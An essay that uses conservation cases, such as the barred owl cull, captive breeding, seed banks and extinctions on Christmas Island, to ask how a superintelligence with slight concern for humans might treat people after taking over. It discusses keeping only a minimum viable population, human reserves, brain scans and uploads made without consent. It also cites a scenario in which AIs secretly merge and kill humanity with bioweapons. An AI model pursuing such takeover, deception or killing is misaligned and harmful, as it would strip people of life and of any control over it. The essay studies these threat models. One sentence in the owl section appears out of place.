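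In August 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to protect northern spotted owls by killing up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. This averages 15,000 a year, less than half a percent of all barred owls, so the plan doesn't endanger the species. Only a few thousand northern spotted owls remain, so the plan allows roughly a hundred barred owls to be killed for each spotted owl now alive. Animal protection groups have sued to stop it. In October 2025 the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution to overturn the plan. By then people had shot about 4,500 barred owls in the region since 2009, 1% of the number the plan permits.

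The movement that opposes such culls is called compassionate conservation. Its supporters, among them the ecologist Arian Wallach, take "first, do no harm" as a guiding principle and say that every wild animal matters as an individual, whether rare or common, native or introduced. The advocacy group Animal Ethics, which is separate from the blog that quotes Regan, gives the example of ruddy ducks, which people have killed in Europe because they interbreed with endangered white-headed ducks. The group argues that the two ducks play the same role in their ecosystem, so the killing protects only the distinctness of one kind of duck.

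Conservation biologists such as Matt Hayward reply that refusing to kill also has victims. A cat on an island may eat hundreds of seabirds, and someone who spares the cat out of compassion has chosen the birds' deaths. This reply is strong for the cat, because it holds even for someone who counts only individuals, but it is much weaker for the owls. For many years the cull would kill far more owls than it could save, and spotted owls eat many small animals, just as barred owls do. The plan makes sense mainly to someone who thinks losing a kind of owl is worse than losing the same number of common owls. The people who approved it evidently think so, and the conservation argument rests on the hope that an AI will share their attitudes.

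### How many members a species needs

Biologists call the smallest population with a good chance of lasting a minimum viable population. Its size depends partly on genetics. A small population loses some inherited variation by chance each generation, and relatives increasingly have to breed with one another. The fraction of variation lost per generation is 1/(2*N*ₑ), where *N*ₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealized population that would lose variation at the same rate.

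In 1980 the Australian geneticist Ian Franklin proposed what became the 50/500 rule. A population with an effective size of 50 loses 1 percent of its genetic variation each generation, which livestock breeders knew their animals could tolerate for a while, but after 100 generations it would have only 37 percent left. With an effective size of 500 it would keep 90 percent over the same time, and Franklin estimated that new mutations would roughly replace what was lost. Real populations are often about ten times their effective size, because many animals never breed and some breed far more than others, so the rule calls for roughly 500 animals in the short run and 5,000 in the long run.

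Later estimates are mostly higher. In 2014 Richard Frankham and colleagues recommended doubling both of Franklin's numbers. A 2007 review by Lochran Traill and colleagues found a median minimum of 4,169 animals across 212 species, drawing also on studies of risks such as bad weather and disease. Other biologists object that species vary too much for any single number to be useful.

The human estimates come mostly from people who study how to send colonists to other stars. The anthropologist John Moore suggested in 2002 that about 160 people would be enough for a voyage of 200 years. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a voyage of 6,300 years and found that 98 people would be enough if they followed strict rules about who had children with whom. Cameron Smith, another anthropologist, recommended about 40,000 people to leave a margin for epidemics and accidents.

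| Estimate | People | Share of 8 billion | One person in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 12 billionths | 82 million |
| Moore | 160 | 20 billionths | 50 million |
| Traill and colleagues' median for other species | 4,169 | 520 billionths | 1.9 million |
| Smith | 40,000 | 5 millionths | 200,000 |

An AI that cared about humanity only as a species could therefore keep 40,000 people alive, let the other 99.9995 percent die, and still achieve its goal. The Red List would at first class humans as Critically Endangered because of the population crash, but that criterion covers only the past three generations, or about 80 years for humans. After that, a stable and secure population of 40,000 could qualify as not threatened.

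Even an AI with billions of galaxies could have a reason to save only some people, because collecting everyone would delay its expansion. If moving everyone into shelters took a month, near the top of Greenblatt's guess, the AI would lose about 16 billion stars (at 190 billion a year), or two for each person. It could pick up 40,000 people from a single city much sooner. An AI that valued only the species would have no reason to wait for the rest, but one that valued each living person at more than two stars would wait.

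The result also depends on what the AI regards as a kind. If it wanted to preserve every human language, it might take 160 speakers of each of the roughly 7,000 languages, or about 1.1 million people. That is 28 times as many as Smith recommends, but still only about one in every 7,000 people alive.

Rolston would object to all of this, because he thinks people can preserve a species properly only in the ecosystem where it evolved. An AI that agreed with him would have to keep much of Earth intact, and most people might survive as a by-product. But it would keep them for the sake of the evolutionary process that produced them, and if they were damaging that process, the AI might decide there were too many of them.

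### Three human practices to compare

People restrain their power over the weak through animal welfare law as well as species protection, and welfare law concerns individual animals. Britain's Animal Welfare Act of 2006 makes it an offense to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering and requires anyone who keeps an animal to meet its needs. It also lets an owner have a healthy dog humanely killed. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture does not apply the federal humane slaughter law to chickens, of which Americans kill more than 9 billion a year. An AI that applied similar rules to people would look after those it kept and avoid hurting them when that was easy, but the rules would also allow it to kill everyone painlessly.

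Governments treat isolated peoples differently. Brazil used to send expeditions to make contact with forest tribes, and newly contacted groups often lost half their members or more to diseases such as influenza and measles. In 1987 the government changed its policy, and it now tries to keep outsiders away from these groups unless the groups seek contact, as India does on North Sentinel Island.

An AI with this attitude would let the people now alive keep living where they are, largely as they choose. It would not cure their diseases unless they asked, and it would give them no say in what happened to the rest of the universe. It would also have to leave Earth intact, which is the slowest of Greenblatt's options. People have found it hard to keep leaving uncontacted groups alone in a similar way. The campaign group Survival International counted 196 such groups in 2025 and said that loggers,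 miners and others threatened many of them, often illegally.

Of the three, non-interference is closest to what Christiano hopes for, since he stresses autonomy and self-determination. But it is weaker evidence, because Brazilian officials and isolated tribes belong to the same species. An official can imagine being a member of such a tribe, and the law recognizes the members' human rights. The conservation record does provide evidence of concern across a large gap in intelligence and power, which this case lacks, but that concern is mainly for species rather than their individual members.

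People do sometimes care about individual animals of other species. In October 1988, sea ice trapped three gray whales near Barrow, Alaska. Local Inupiat hunters cut breathing holes for them, the National Guard sent helicopters, and the Soviet Union sent two icebreakers. The effort cost more than $1 million. One whale disappeared under the ice, and the other two reached open water. The eastern Pacific had about 20,000 gray whales at the time, so the species did not need the rescue. The rescuers wanted those particular whales to live and helped them escape, which the whales were visibly trying to do. This is much closer to Christiano's kindness than a recovery plan is. But television covered these whales for most of three weeks, and thousands of other whales and dolphins drowned in fishing nets that year with no comparable rescue effort.

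## Zoos, frozen cells, seed banks and stored minds

When people can't protect a species where it lives, they sometimes keep it somewhere else, which is called ex situ conservation. This can mean keeping a herd in a zoo, seeds in a freezer or a few cells in liquid nitrogen, and each preserves different aspects of the species. An AI with slight concern for humans would have a similar range of options, from keeping living people in a reserve to storing a file from which it could make new ones.

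### Zoos and breeding programs

Every zoo population descends from a limited number of founders, animals taken from the wild. A group of *n* unrelated founders carries on average 1 − 1/(2*n*) of the wild population's genetic variation, so even ten founders carry 95 percent of it. But so few founders tend to miss rare gene variants, so biologists recommend starting with 30 to 50. The population then loses more variation in every generation.

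Breeding programs try to slow this loss. A studbook records each animal's parents, and a coordinator uses it to work out how closely each animal is related to the rest. The coordinator then recommends pairing the animals with the fewest relatives, moving them between zoos if necessary. *Extinct in the Wild* (Smith, Abeli and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the effective size of captive populations averages 26 percent of the actual number of animals, well above the 10 percent common in the wild. But in one analysis of American programs, zoos fulfilled 57 percent of the recommendations to move an animal and only 20 percent of those to breed a particular pair.

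The same calculation can also be a reason to kill an animal. In 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe named Marius because the European breeding program already had enough giraffes with similar genes.

Captivity also changes animals, since those that breed well in it leave the most offspring. Hitoshi Araki and colleagues found in 2007 that steelhead trout from an Oregon hatchery lost about 40 percent of their ability to reproduce in the wild for each generation their family had spent in captivity. Some of what captive animals lose is learned rather than genetic. The Hawaiian crow, or ʻalalā, died out in the wild in 2002, and captive crows no longer make the loud calls that wild ones used to defend their territories. Conservationists released 30 young crows between 2017 and 2019, after training them to fear the native hawk. Most died, and the conservationists recaptured the last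 five in 2020. They tried again in 2024 on Maui, where that hawk doesn't live.

### Species that exist only in human care

The IUCN classifies a species as Extinct in the Wild if it survives only in captivity, in cultivation or well outside its former range. Smith and colleagues traced 95 species that had depended entirely on human care at some point since 1950 and recorded what had happened to them by 2022.

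| Status in 2022 | Animals | Plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still only in human care | 33 | 39 | 72 |
| Living in the wild again | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Extinct | 9 | 2 | 11 |

So 84 of the 95 still exist, and most of them would have vanished if nobody had collected them. The exceptions include two African cycads that disappeared from the wild because collectors took them for the ornamental plant trade.

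Many of the surviving species are vulnerable. Of the 13 animal species with founder records, eight began with fewer than 30 founders, and at least seven of the plant species began with one plant. Of the 30 animal species with population figures, half had fewer than 500 members and only six had more than 1,500. Most of the animal species lived at four institutions or fewer. The Socorro dove, a Mexican island bird, descends from 17 doves that went to a Californian breeder in 1925, and it has now spent about 37 generations in captivity. A population with an effective size of 50 would lose 31 percent of its genetic variation over that many generations.

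The IUCN does not track how species that are extinct in the wild fare in captivity, because the Red List assesses only wild populations. The lead researcher, Donal Smith, calls such species "sort of an ignored part of conservation" in Mongabay's *Last chance study highlights perilous state of extinct in the wild species* (2023). Père David's deer numbered more than 9,000 in China but was still listed as extinct in the wild, as were species with only a few dozen animals left. One of those species, the Catarina pupfish, died out in captivity.

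AFP (2023) reported that nearly half of the 84 species on the official list had not benefited from any attempt to return them to the wild. The share is higher, because Smith and colleagues found that 12 of the 84 did not belong on the list. Of the remaining 72, 41 (57 percent) had never been released into the wild. The original threat often remains. The Guam kingfisher can't return to Guam because the introduced snakes that wiped it out there still live on the island, so in 2024 conservationists released nine of the birds on Palmyra Atoll, thousands of kilometers away.

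Rescue also has to start in time. On Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, biologists took two species of lizard into captivity in 2009, three years before the last sighting of either in the wild. They also proposed catching the island's pipistrelle, a small bat, but it was gone by the time the authorities agreed.

Przewalski's horse shows how well captive breeding can work. The last confirmed sighting of a wild one was in Mongolia in 1969. The horses alive today descend from about a dozen wild-caught horses and have a little domestic ancestry. Zoos bred them, and in 1992 conservationists began returning some to Mongolia, where they now form herds, raise foals and cope with wolves and hard winters. The IUCN has reclassified the species from Extinct in the Wild to Critically Endangered and then to Endangered. Any loss of genetic variation or wild behaviour was evidently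 small enough for the horses to live without keepers.

### Frozen cells and cloned ferrets

Frozen cells take up far less room than a herd, and they don't change in storage. The best-known collection is the Frozen Zoo in San Diego, which the pathologist Kurt Benirschke started in the 1970s. It holds, in liquid nitrogen at −196 degrees Celsius, living cells from more than 11,000 animals of about 1,300 species and subspecies.

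Frozen cells have already helped the black-footed ferret. All the ferrets in the American breeding program descended from seven animals until scientists cloned Willa, a wild-caught ferret who died in 1988 and left no living descendants. They replaced the nucleus of a domestic ferret's egg with the nucleus of one of Willa's frozen cells, and a domestic ferret carried the embryo. The first clone, Elizabeth Ann, was born in December 2020, and two more followed in 2023. One of those, Antonia, gave birth in 2024, and two of her kits survived, which returned Willa's genes to the population 36 years after she died.

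Elizabeth Ann is nearly Willa's identical twin, but she has none of Willa's memories and never learned to hunt on a prairie. She also has a little domestic ferret DNA, because mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have their own DNA, and hers came from the domestic ferret's egg.

The northern white rhinoceros depends on similar methods. Only two are left, Najin and her daughter Fatu, both in Kenya, and neither can carry a pregnancy. The last male died in 2018. A team called BioRescue combines Fatu's eggs with frozen sperm to make embryos for southern white rhino surrogates. It achieved the first pregnancy from a rhino embryo transfer in 2023, using a southern white embryo, but the surrogate died of an infection. By late 2025 the team had more than 30 northern white embryos and had begun transferring them, but no calf had been born. Researchers also hope to turn frozen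 skin cells from other rhinos into eggs and sperm, because calves bred only from Fatu's eggs would all have the same genetic mother.

The team is in a hurry partly because it wants a calf to grow up with Najin and Fatu and learn from them how a northern white rhino behaves, which frozen cells don't preserve. Freezing cells also doesn't guarantee that anyone will know how to use them. The San Diego collection includes cells from the poʻouli, a Hawaiian bird whose last known member died in 2004, but standard cloning methods don't work on birds.

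### Seed banks

Plants are easier to store because their seeds can lie dormant. If a gene bank dries suitable seeds and freezes them at about −18°C, many will still sprout after decades and some after centuries. Gene banks test samples now and then, and grow fresh seed when too few sprout.

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008 inside an Arctic mountain, is a backup for other gene banks. It holds more than 1.3 million samples, almost all of them from food crops and their wild relatives. Each gene bank keeps ownership of the seeds it deposits, and only it may withdraw them. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas made the first withdrawal in 2015, after war in Syria had driven it from its gene bank near Aleppo. It took back about 38,000 samples, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and began returning fresh seed in 2017.

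The system worked as intended, but it relied on people outside the vault who knew what the seeds were and had land to plant them on. Stored seeds also stop adapting, so a variety that suited its valley in 1985 may not suit that valley after a century of warming.

Some seeds die if they dry out, including those of cacao, avocado, mango and oak. Sarah Wyse and colleagues estimated in 2018 that 36 percent of critically endangered plants have such seeds. Either gardeners must keep these species as living plants, or laboratories must try freezing their embryos and shoot tips. Seed banks also lack many species whose seeds could probably be dried. Of the 39 plant species that are extinct in the wild, Smith and colleagues could model 35, and predicted that 31 of those have seeds that tolerate drying. Dedicated seed banks reported holding only 11 of the 39.

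### The "dire wolf"

In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. It had read dire wolf DNA from a tooth and a skull, then made 20 edits to the genome of gray wolf cells. It cloned the edited cells, and surrogate dogs gave birth to three big, pale pups.

Fifteen of Colossal's 20 edits to the gray wolf genome copied dire wolf variants. Colossal estimates that the two species share 99.5 percent of their DNA. A wolf's genome has about 2.4 billion letters, so the species differ at some 12 million of them, and the company copied roughly one in 800,000 of those differences. The IUCN's specialists on the dog family concluded that the pups were neither dire wolves nor substitutes for them. Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, first defended calling them dire wolves by arguing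 that biologists may define a species by its appearance. She later told *New Scientist* that the animals were gray wolves with 20 edits.

Whether the pups count depends on what makes an animal a member of its species. They may pass on appearance, but they fail on whole genome and on descent, which is what matters to Rolston. Elizabeth Ann does much better on genome and descent. A Hawaiian crow that has lost its calls passes on all three, because none of these standards covers how an animal lives.

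An AI might face the same question about humans. If it valued them for a few visible traits, it could settle for creatures with those traits and little else. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research raised this possibility, pointing out that a plush toy can satisfy someone's wish for a pet, and thought many human desires work this way. The wish to preserve a species may be an exception, since biologists were among the first to object to Colossal's claim.

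### People in a reserve

Greenblatt says an AI could keep people in shelters while it rebuilt the planet around them. These shelters are the closest human counterpart to a zoo, and life there would not have to be unpleasant. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, the computer scientist Matt Jones (2026) begins with his two dogs, which have good food, health care and play, and do no chores. Their distant ancestors were wolves that hunted and took risks. He uses the dogs to consider what people could gain and lose if AI domesticated them.

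The largest loss would be self-government. Some political philosophers, notably Philip Pettit, hold that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if he never does. By this standard, nobody in the reserve would be free, because the AI could change the rules whenever it chose. People would have no way to appeal or leave.

Nesov is more hopeful about how much freedom could remain. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he observes that people obey the laws of physics in every detail, yet physics doesn't coerce them. He thinks a superintelligence could likewise run the world while weaker minds still made their own decisions. He also sees no reason for it to run their part of the world badly once it had decided to keep them. But they would have too few resources to ever grow into minds as powerful as the AI.

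The comparison with physics helps up to a point, since people in a reserve might choose their friends, work and beliefs as freely as anyone does now. But physics has no preferences, so nobody needs to please it. If a superintelligence could overturn any decision a town council made, the council would have reason to avoid annoying it, and over time people might stop proposing anything that could.

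The fewer people the AI kept, the more closely it would have to manage them. It would need no studbook for all 8 billion, but if it kept only a hundred or so, as in the smallest estimates for a starship crew, someone would have to decide who had children with whom. Release could also become impossible. If the AI's factories had boiled the oceans, Earth could no longer support people, just as Guam could no longer support its kingfishers.

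### Scans, uploads and records

An AI could instead store people's minds. Researchers now map a brain's wiring by cutting the brain into very thin slices and photographing them, which destroys it. In 2024 they completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many. A map of connections may also leave out details that a working copy would need. An upload would be a working copy that runs as a mind. Until one can be made, a scan is only stored data, much as the poʻouli's frozen cells are not a living bird.

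*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, includes an example of stored minds. In the ending where America and China race each other, their AIs secretly agree to merge into a single successor. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way of its factories, kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and hunts down the rest with drones. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies for "future study or revival". According to a note in the scenario, this arguably means that only a few people actually died.

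The main text is much gloomier than the note. It calls the stored genomes and scans the "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era" and doesn't describe anyone being revived. The AI does make new human-like creatures, which the scenario describes as being to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in imitation offices and excitedly approve of everything the AI does. They might look enough like people to pass for them, as Colossal's pups might pass for dire wolves, but it would be strange to say that humanity had survived in them while the people themselves were in storage.

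Nesov's plan for restarting humanity from genetic data and internet archives would give a more faithful result, because the new people would have complete human genomes and the AIs would try to restore the culture as well. Nesov says that this would kill everyone now alive while preserving "the future of humanity". He defines that phrase as all later developments and minds that originate in modern civilization, and allows that few or none of them may be biological humans in the distant future.

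Greenblatt instead counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He excludes any humans an AI creates later who aren't really "downstream of currently living humans". Nesov's new people would be a borderline case, since their genomes would come from living people but no parent would have raised them. Whatever one calls the outcome, nobody alive today would experience it. The restart would help humanity as a species but not the people who had died, just as cloning Willa helped her species but not Willa herself.

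### Why a keeper might prefer storage

Storage may use fewer resources than keeping people alive, though Greenblatt now thinks the difference between bodies and uploads is small. Storage would also prevent people from building a rival AI and from changing, which would matter to an AI that was interested in humans exactly as it found them. Above all, it would let the AI put off deciding what to do with them.

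Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes developed this last point. An AI that had just taken over wouldn't know whether aliens existed or what they might want to buy. Some might want humans to be free and happy. Others might be curious collectors, or might prefer an untouched copy to people who had spent millions of years developing in poor conditions. Scans would let the AI sell to all of these buyers, and it could even rebuild the solar system for one who wanted it. It would lose only the few who insisted on the original.

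Greenblatt found this prediction surprising. He expects that much of any effort to save humans would come from a wish to give them what they want, held either by the AI itself or by a buyer who would pay it not to do things that people consider as bad as death. The commenter replied that aliens could want many other things, and might respect human wishes about as much as humans respect the wishes of trees.

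A scan keeps options open only if it captured everything that matters, which weakens the argument from options. An AI can scan a living person again later with better equipment, but if it has killed the person, it can't recover details the first scan missed. Conservationists follow this reasoning when they can. They froze Willa's cells while other ferrets were still alive, and the gene banks that send seeds to Svalbard keep their own collections. A careful AI would store scans and also keep the people alive, unless it was in a great hurry.

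A stored person would also depend entirely on the keeper. Svalbard's depositors can ask for their seeds back, as the researchers from Aleppo did, but a stored person could not ask for anything. Soares has described an AI that kills everyone but keeps scans of them in case it meets aliens who want them. He concedes that friendly aliens might buy the scans and give the people a small place to live. He doesn't regard this as humanity striking a bargain, because people would have lost everything and would be relying on the competence and compassion of strangers.

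### Does an upload without consent count as death?

Suppose an AI scans a woman's brain against her will, destroys her body, and runs the upload in a pleasant simulated world. After a month, the upload says she is glad. Greenblatt would not count this as death. He counts an upload without consent as death only if the person wouldn't be fine with it on reflection, which includes strongly disliking what happens to them afterward. His view is somewhat like how one might treat a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient and correctly expects the patient to approve.

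He would also count it as death if an AI rewired people's brains to make them approve of it, or changed them into extremely different people without their informed consent. He agrees with a commenter that an upload the AI pauses and never runs again is dead. But he expects that an AI that had made uploads and had any motive to run them would do so, because running a few takes so little of its resources.

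Soares says most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them, and would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies and a machine later ran a copy of their brains. The copy might have a lovely life, or the AI might distort it beyond recognition or keep it in an alien zoo. He was somewhat persuaded that predicting everyone will die without mentioning such possibilities could mislead people, and he considered adding footnotes, though he did not expect readers to find them very comforting. One of Greenblatt's commenters suspected that many people, especially religious people who hope their souls will live on, would find these alternatives more frightening than ordinary death.

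Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of their book's supplement. Someone who shouts "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison isn't denying that a brilliant doctor might save the friend but leave him paralyzed from the neck down. This is a fair defense of such a warning, but it doesn't settle whether the paralyzed friend, or the upload, is alive.

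Part of the dispute is about personal identity. In the discussion of Nesov's post, one participant had decided against cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can restore them, because they cared about their own first-person experience continuing. They thought a restored copy would be more like a twin who had split off late in life. Another participant replied that a superintelligence might infer a whole mind from the positions of molecules in a frozen brain, because the important structures are large enough to leave traces even after a lot of damage. The first participant was partly persuaded that someone similar could return, but still doubted that it would be them.

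More information about the brain wouldn't resolve that doubt. Some philosophers think a person survives if her memories and character continue, and others think she needs the same living brain. Derek Parfit argued in the 1980s that identity matters less than people suppose, and that a future self with the right psychological connections is about as good as ordinary survival. Someone who agrees with him has much less reason to fear a good upload, even if she would still resent being uploaded without being asked.

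The upload's later approval can't show that it is the same person as the woman who died. If it is, her approval counts for a lot, as the patient's does, but a mere copy's gratitude is not the dead woman's consent, just as Elizabeth Ann's good health is not Willa's. So Greenblatt's test works only for someone who already accepts that an upload can be the same person.

Even for that person, consent could be doubtful. The commenter who argued for scans thinks most people would choose uploading once they fully understood it, and that an AI might reasonably claim to know their minds better than they did. But the same commenter imagines an AI that first limits people's choices to dying, living on in poor conditions, or accepting an upload with a thousand times the standard of living. Most would choose the upload, which the commenter regards as ambiguous consent at best. Greenblatt concedes that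 the question is messy. He considers it natural for an AI to avoid uploading people who see uploading as death unless it has no better option, and he says that counting every upload without informed consent as death would make little difference to his estimates. But if AIs preferred storage, that definition would determine whether billions of people counted as having died.

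## Why cheap protection still fails or ends

Australia had a law to protect the Christmas Island pipistrelle and a minister who said he wanted to save it, yet the bat died out while scientists were counting it. Saving it would have cost Australia very little. Cases like this test the argument's fourth premise, that slight concern is enough to make an agent accept a small cost. Governments also withdraw protection they have given, which is relevant to the sixth premise, that the protection would last.

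### The Christmas Island pipistrelle

The pipistrelle weighed about 3.5 grams and was still common on its island in 1984. In *Acting fast helps avoid extinction*, Martin, Nally and colleagues (2012) reconstructed its decline from reports and from interviews with scientists and officials. Surveys in 1994 and 1998 found that its numbers had dropped markedly. The government listed the bat as endangered in 2001, adopted a recovery plan in 2004 and reclassified it as critically endangered in 2006. By then its numbers had fallen by more than 80 percent in about a decade.

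In 2006 the scientists monitoring the bats urged the environment minister to have the remaining ones caught, so that some would be safe while researchers looked for the cause of the decline. The government's scientific committee on threatened species advised that captive breeding might become necessary, but it wanted resources to go first toward finding the cause. Nobody ever established the cause, though introduced predators are the most likely one. In 2008 the government's main environmental grant program rejected an application to study the cause, according to *The contribution of policy, law, management, research, and advocacy failings* (Woinarski, Garnett and colleagues, 2017), a review of how Australia lost this bat and two other animals.

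There were an estimated 500 to 1,000 pipistrelles in early 2007 and perhaps fewer than 20 by January 2009. Lindy Lumsden, the biologist who had first documented the decline, predicted that the species would be extinct by June. She recommended catching the survivors immediately and breeding them on the island for ten years. Papers published by the Australian Government put the cost at A$4.9 million, or A$490,000 a year. That is about 2 cents a year for each Australian, and roughly 0.4 millionths of the country's annual output.

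The scientific committee discussed the plan by telephone on February 3. Members agreed that the bat was almost certain to die out in the wild, but worried about the risks of catching the last few and about founding a colony with so few animals. They recommended practicing for three months on a common mainland relative. The minister, Peter Garrett, accepted this advice and said no one knew how to keep the bats alive for breeding. Martin and colleagues disagree, pointing out that techniques for keeping related bats had existed for 40 years.

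A second panel recommended capture on June 28, and the government agreed on July 1. In August the rescuers detected a single pipistrelle but could not catch it. Monitors recorded its last call on August 26, 2009.

The committee's chair questioned spending millions on one species when the whole island's wildlife was in decline. But Garrett said the government had already spent about A$4 million on reducing the island's invasive yellow crazy ants, which is nearly as much as the breeding program would have cost. Scientific American's *Last chance to save the Christmas Island bat fails* reports that after the rescue failed, Garrett promised another A$1 million for projects that included helping the island's migrating red crabs, a tourist attraction.

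Martin and colleagues mainly blame how the government made decisions. The people who knew the bat best had no authority to act, and no decision-maker was accountable if it went extinct. The government could have started breeding in 2006, or openly decided to let the bat go and spend the money on other species. Instead it put off the choice until it was too late to save the bat. Martin and colleagues concede that breeding might have failed and that giving up might have been defensible.

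Their claim that the government delayed for at least three years is disputable. Woinarski and colleagues date the first appeal for captive breeding to 2008, and say the researchers who wrote the 2004 recovery plan had not thought captive breeding necessary. John Woinarski himself took part in the telephone meeting that recommended practicing on another bat. He has since called the extinction "the first irretrievable failure" of Australia's environmental legislation, according to Australian Geographic's *‘The first irretrievable failure of the EPBC Act’*. But even if nobody was at fault before 2009, the government spent nearly five months of that year waiting while the last bats disappeared.

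Australia did better with the orange-bellied parrot. In March 2010 an analysis suggested that it would be extinct in the wild within three to five years. Its recovery team decided to enlarge the captive flock, and work began within a day. The team had existed since 1983 and the captive flock since 1986, so nobody had to set up a committee or practice on another species. Mongabay's *Island bat goes extinct after Australian officials hesitate* (2012) reports that Tara Martin, who led the study, considers this team the main difference between the two cases. The wild flock later shrank to 17 birds, but releases from captivity have sustained it.

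The parrot was also prettier than the bat. Martin and colleagues compare both with two American birds: the California condor, which recovered after biologists finished catching the remaining birds in 1987, and the poʻouli, which was down to three birds when officials decided to catch them. The two surviving species are large or colorful, while the two lost ones were small island animals. Four cases are too few to show how much the outcomes depended on leadership and how much on the animals' charisma.

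### The Bramble Cay melomys

The Bramble Cay melomys was a small rodent that lived on a single sand island at the northern end of the Great Barrier Reef. The island covered about five hectares and rose no more than 3 meters above the sea. Visitors in the late 1970s saw several hundred melomys. *Recovery Plan for the Bramble Cay Melomys Melomys rubicola* (Latch, 2008) reports that biologists trapped 42 in 1998 and estimated a population of about 93. Using the same method, they trapped 10 in 2002 and 12 in 2004.

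Humane Society International's *Bramble Cay melomys extinction* says the group recognized the threat in 1996, twelve years before the government agreed on a recovery plan. The plan listed erosion as the main danger and warned that a major cyclone could wipe out the population. It proposed annual trapping surveys, searches for other populations, and publicity, but not captive breeding or moving some of the animals to a safer island.

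Woinarski and colleagues attribute this omission to the Queensland environment department, or one or two people in it, who disliked captive breeding and refused to accept any plan that included it. The national department gave way. Woinarski and colleagues found no record of any work devoted to conserving the animal, so even the monitoring seems not to have happened. In 2013 a national grant program rejected an application for the first substantial research project on the animal.

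The last reported sighting of the melomys was in 2009. After a short search in March 2014 found nothing, biologists prepared to return and rescue any survivors. They spent five months seeking permission for captive breeding, according to Gizmodo, then searched the island from August 29 to September 5 and found no survivors. Storm surges had probably flooded the island, drowning animals and killing the plants they ate. When the team announced the extinction in 2016, team member Luke Leung cautioned that the melomys or a close relative might still live in Papua New Guinea (University of Queensland, 2016).

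No one seems to have published an estimate of what a rescue would have cost. Ian Gynther, who led the search, called captive breeding expensive, partly because the colony might have had to continue indefinitely. Island Conservation, a group that works to prevent extinctions on islands, says it would have been inexpensive. Both could be right, since an expense that strains a small wildlife team's budget is trivial for a national government. But the government acts only if somebody raises the matter with the right official and that official agrees.

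A third Australian species, a lizard called the forest skink that lived only on Christmas Island, was lost partly because of one official's decision. In 2006 the government employee who knew most about its decline tried to nominate it for legal protection, but a superior said not to. The government listed the skink in January 2014, four months before the last one died in captivity. Lindenmayer and colleagues (2013) collected 34 cases from around the world in which a species disappeared, from one area or entirely, while people were monitoring it.

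### The snail darter and the Tellico Dam

The snail darter is a finger-length fish that a biologist discovered in the Little Tennessee River in 1973. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, was building the Tellico Dam there, which would flood the only place the fish was then known to live. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act later in 1973, and the government listed the fish as endangered in 1975.

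In June 1978 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Authority could not finish the dam, though it was nearly complete and had cost more than $100 million. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". Congress responded within months by creating a committee of seven senior officials that could exempt projects from the act. It soon became known as the God Squad because it could allow a species to die out.

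The committee considered Tellico in January 1979 and unanimously refused an exemption. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser and a member of the committee, pointed out that the dam's benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. Protecting the fish would therefore have saved the country money. But the dam had supporters in Tennessee, and their congressman, John Duncan, attached an exemption to a large spending bill. Congress passed the bill, President Jimmy Carter signed it in September, and the Authority closed the dam's gates in November.

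The fish survived because biologists had moved some to another river and later found more elsewhere. The government removed it from the endangered list in 2022. A genetic study published in 2025 concluded that it was an eastern population of another darter, not a separate species.

Tellico is an unusual example of cheap protection because stopping the dam meant abandoning most of what the country had already spent on it, though that money was gone whether or not the Authority finished. Congress had passed the act almost unanimously six years earlier, and there is little reason to think its members had stopped caring about endangered species in general. But few of them cared enough about this fish to oppose colleagues who badly wanted the dam.

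### The Endangered Species Act since 2025

The committee rarely met after Tellico. It granted exemptions for a Wyoming dam in 1979 and for logging in spotted owl habitat in 1992. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump declared an energy emergency and ordered the committee to meet at least every three months.

On March 31, 2026, in its first decision on an exemption in more than 30 years, the committee exempted oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico. The law requires an exemption if the secretary of defense finds it necessary for national security, as Pete Hegseth had. The species most at risk is Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf and numbers about 50. In 2025 the government's own fisheries scientists had concluded that ships serving the industry were likely to jeopardize the whale's survival unless they took further steps to avoid hitting it,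 which would have cost far less than stopping the drilling.

The administration has also tried to narrow the act without changing its text. The act forbids people to "harm" a listed animal, and for decades the government interpreted this to include destroying habitat the animal needs. In April 2025 officials proposed dropping that interpretation. In November they proposed four more rules. One would stop newly listed threatened species from automatically receiving full protection. Another would let officials describe the economic effects of listing a species, although the decision must still rest on science.

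American protection changes partly because voters replace the people in charge, which would not happen under a single superintelligence with stable goals. But even without elections, a promise to protect something "whatever the cost" may last only until it burdens someone who can change the rules, as Tellico and the Gulf exemption show. Humans under a superintelligence would be in the same position as the fish at Tellico, because the AI could always change its own rules.

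### Impatience, racing and neglect in an AI

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt discusses why an AI that cared slightly about humans might still let its industry kill them. It might be too impatient to wait for people to reach safety, it might be racing other AIs, or it might never get around to saving them.

Impatience becomes a problem, he says, if the AI would count a month's delay as a loss of much more than one part in a million. Even an AI that valued resources only 0.0012 percent less for each year it had to wait would lose a millionth of their value by waiting a month. Governments often use a rate of about 3 percent a year to compare present and future benefits, which is 2,500 times as high.

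Greenblatt thinks most forms of impatience would also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI would gain less from taking over, especially if the takeover took so long that much of its value to the AI had faded, and it would be more willing to accept a deal from humans. But its impatience would not help people after a takeover.

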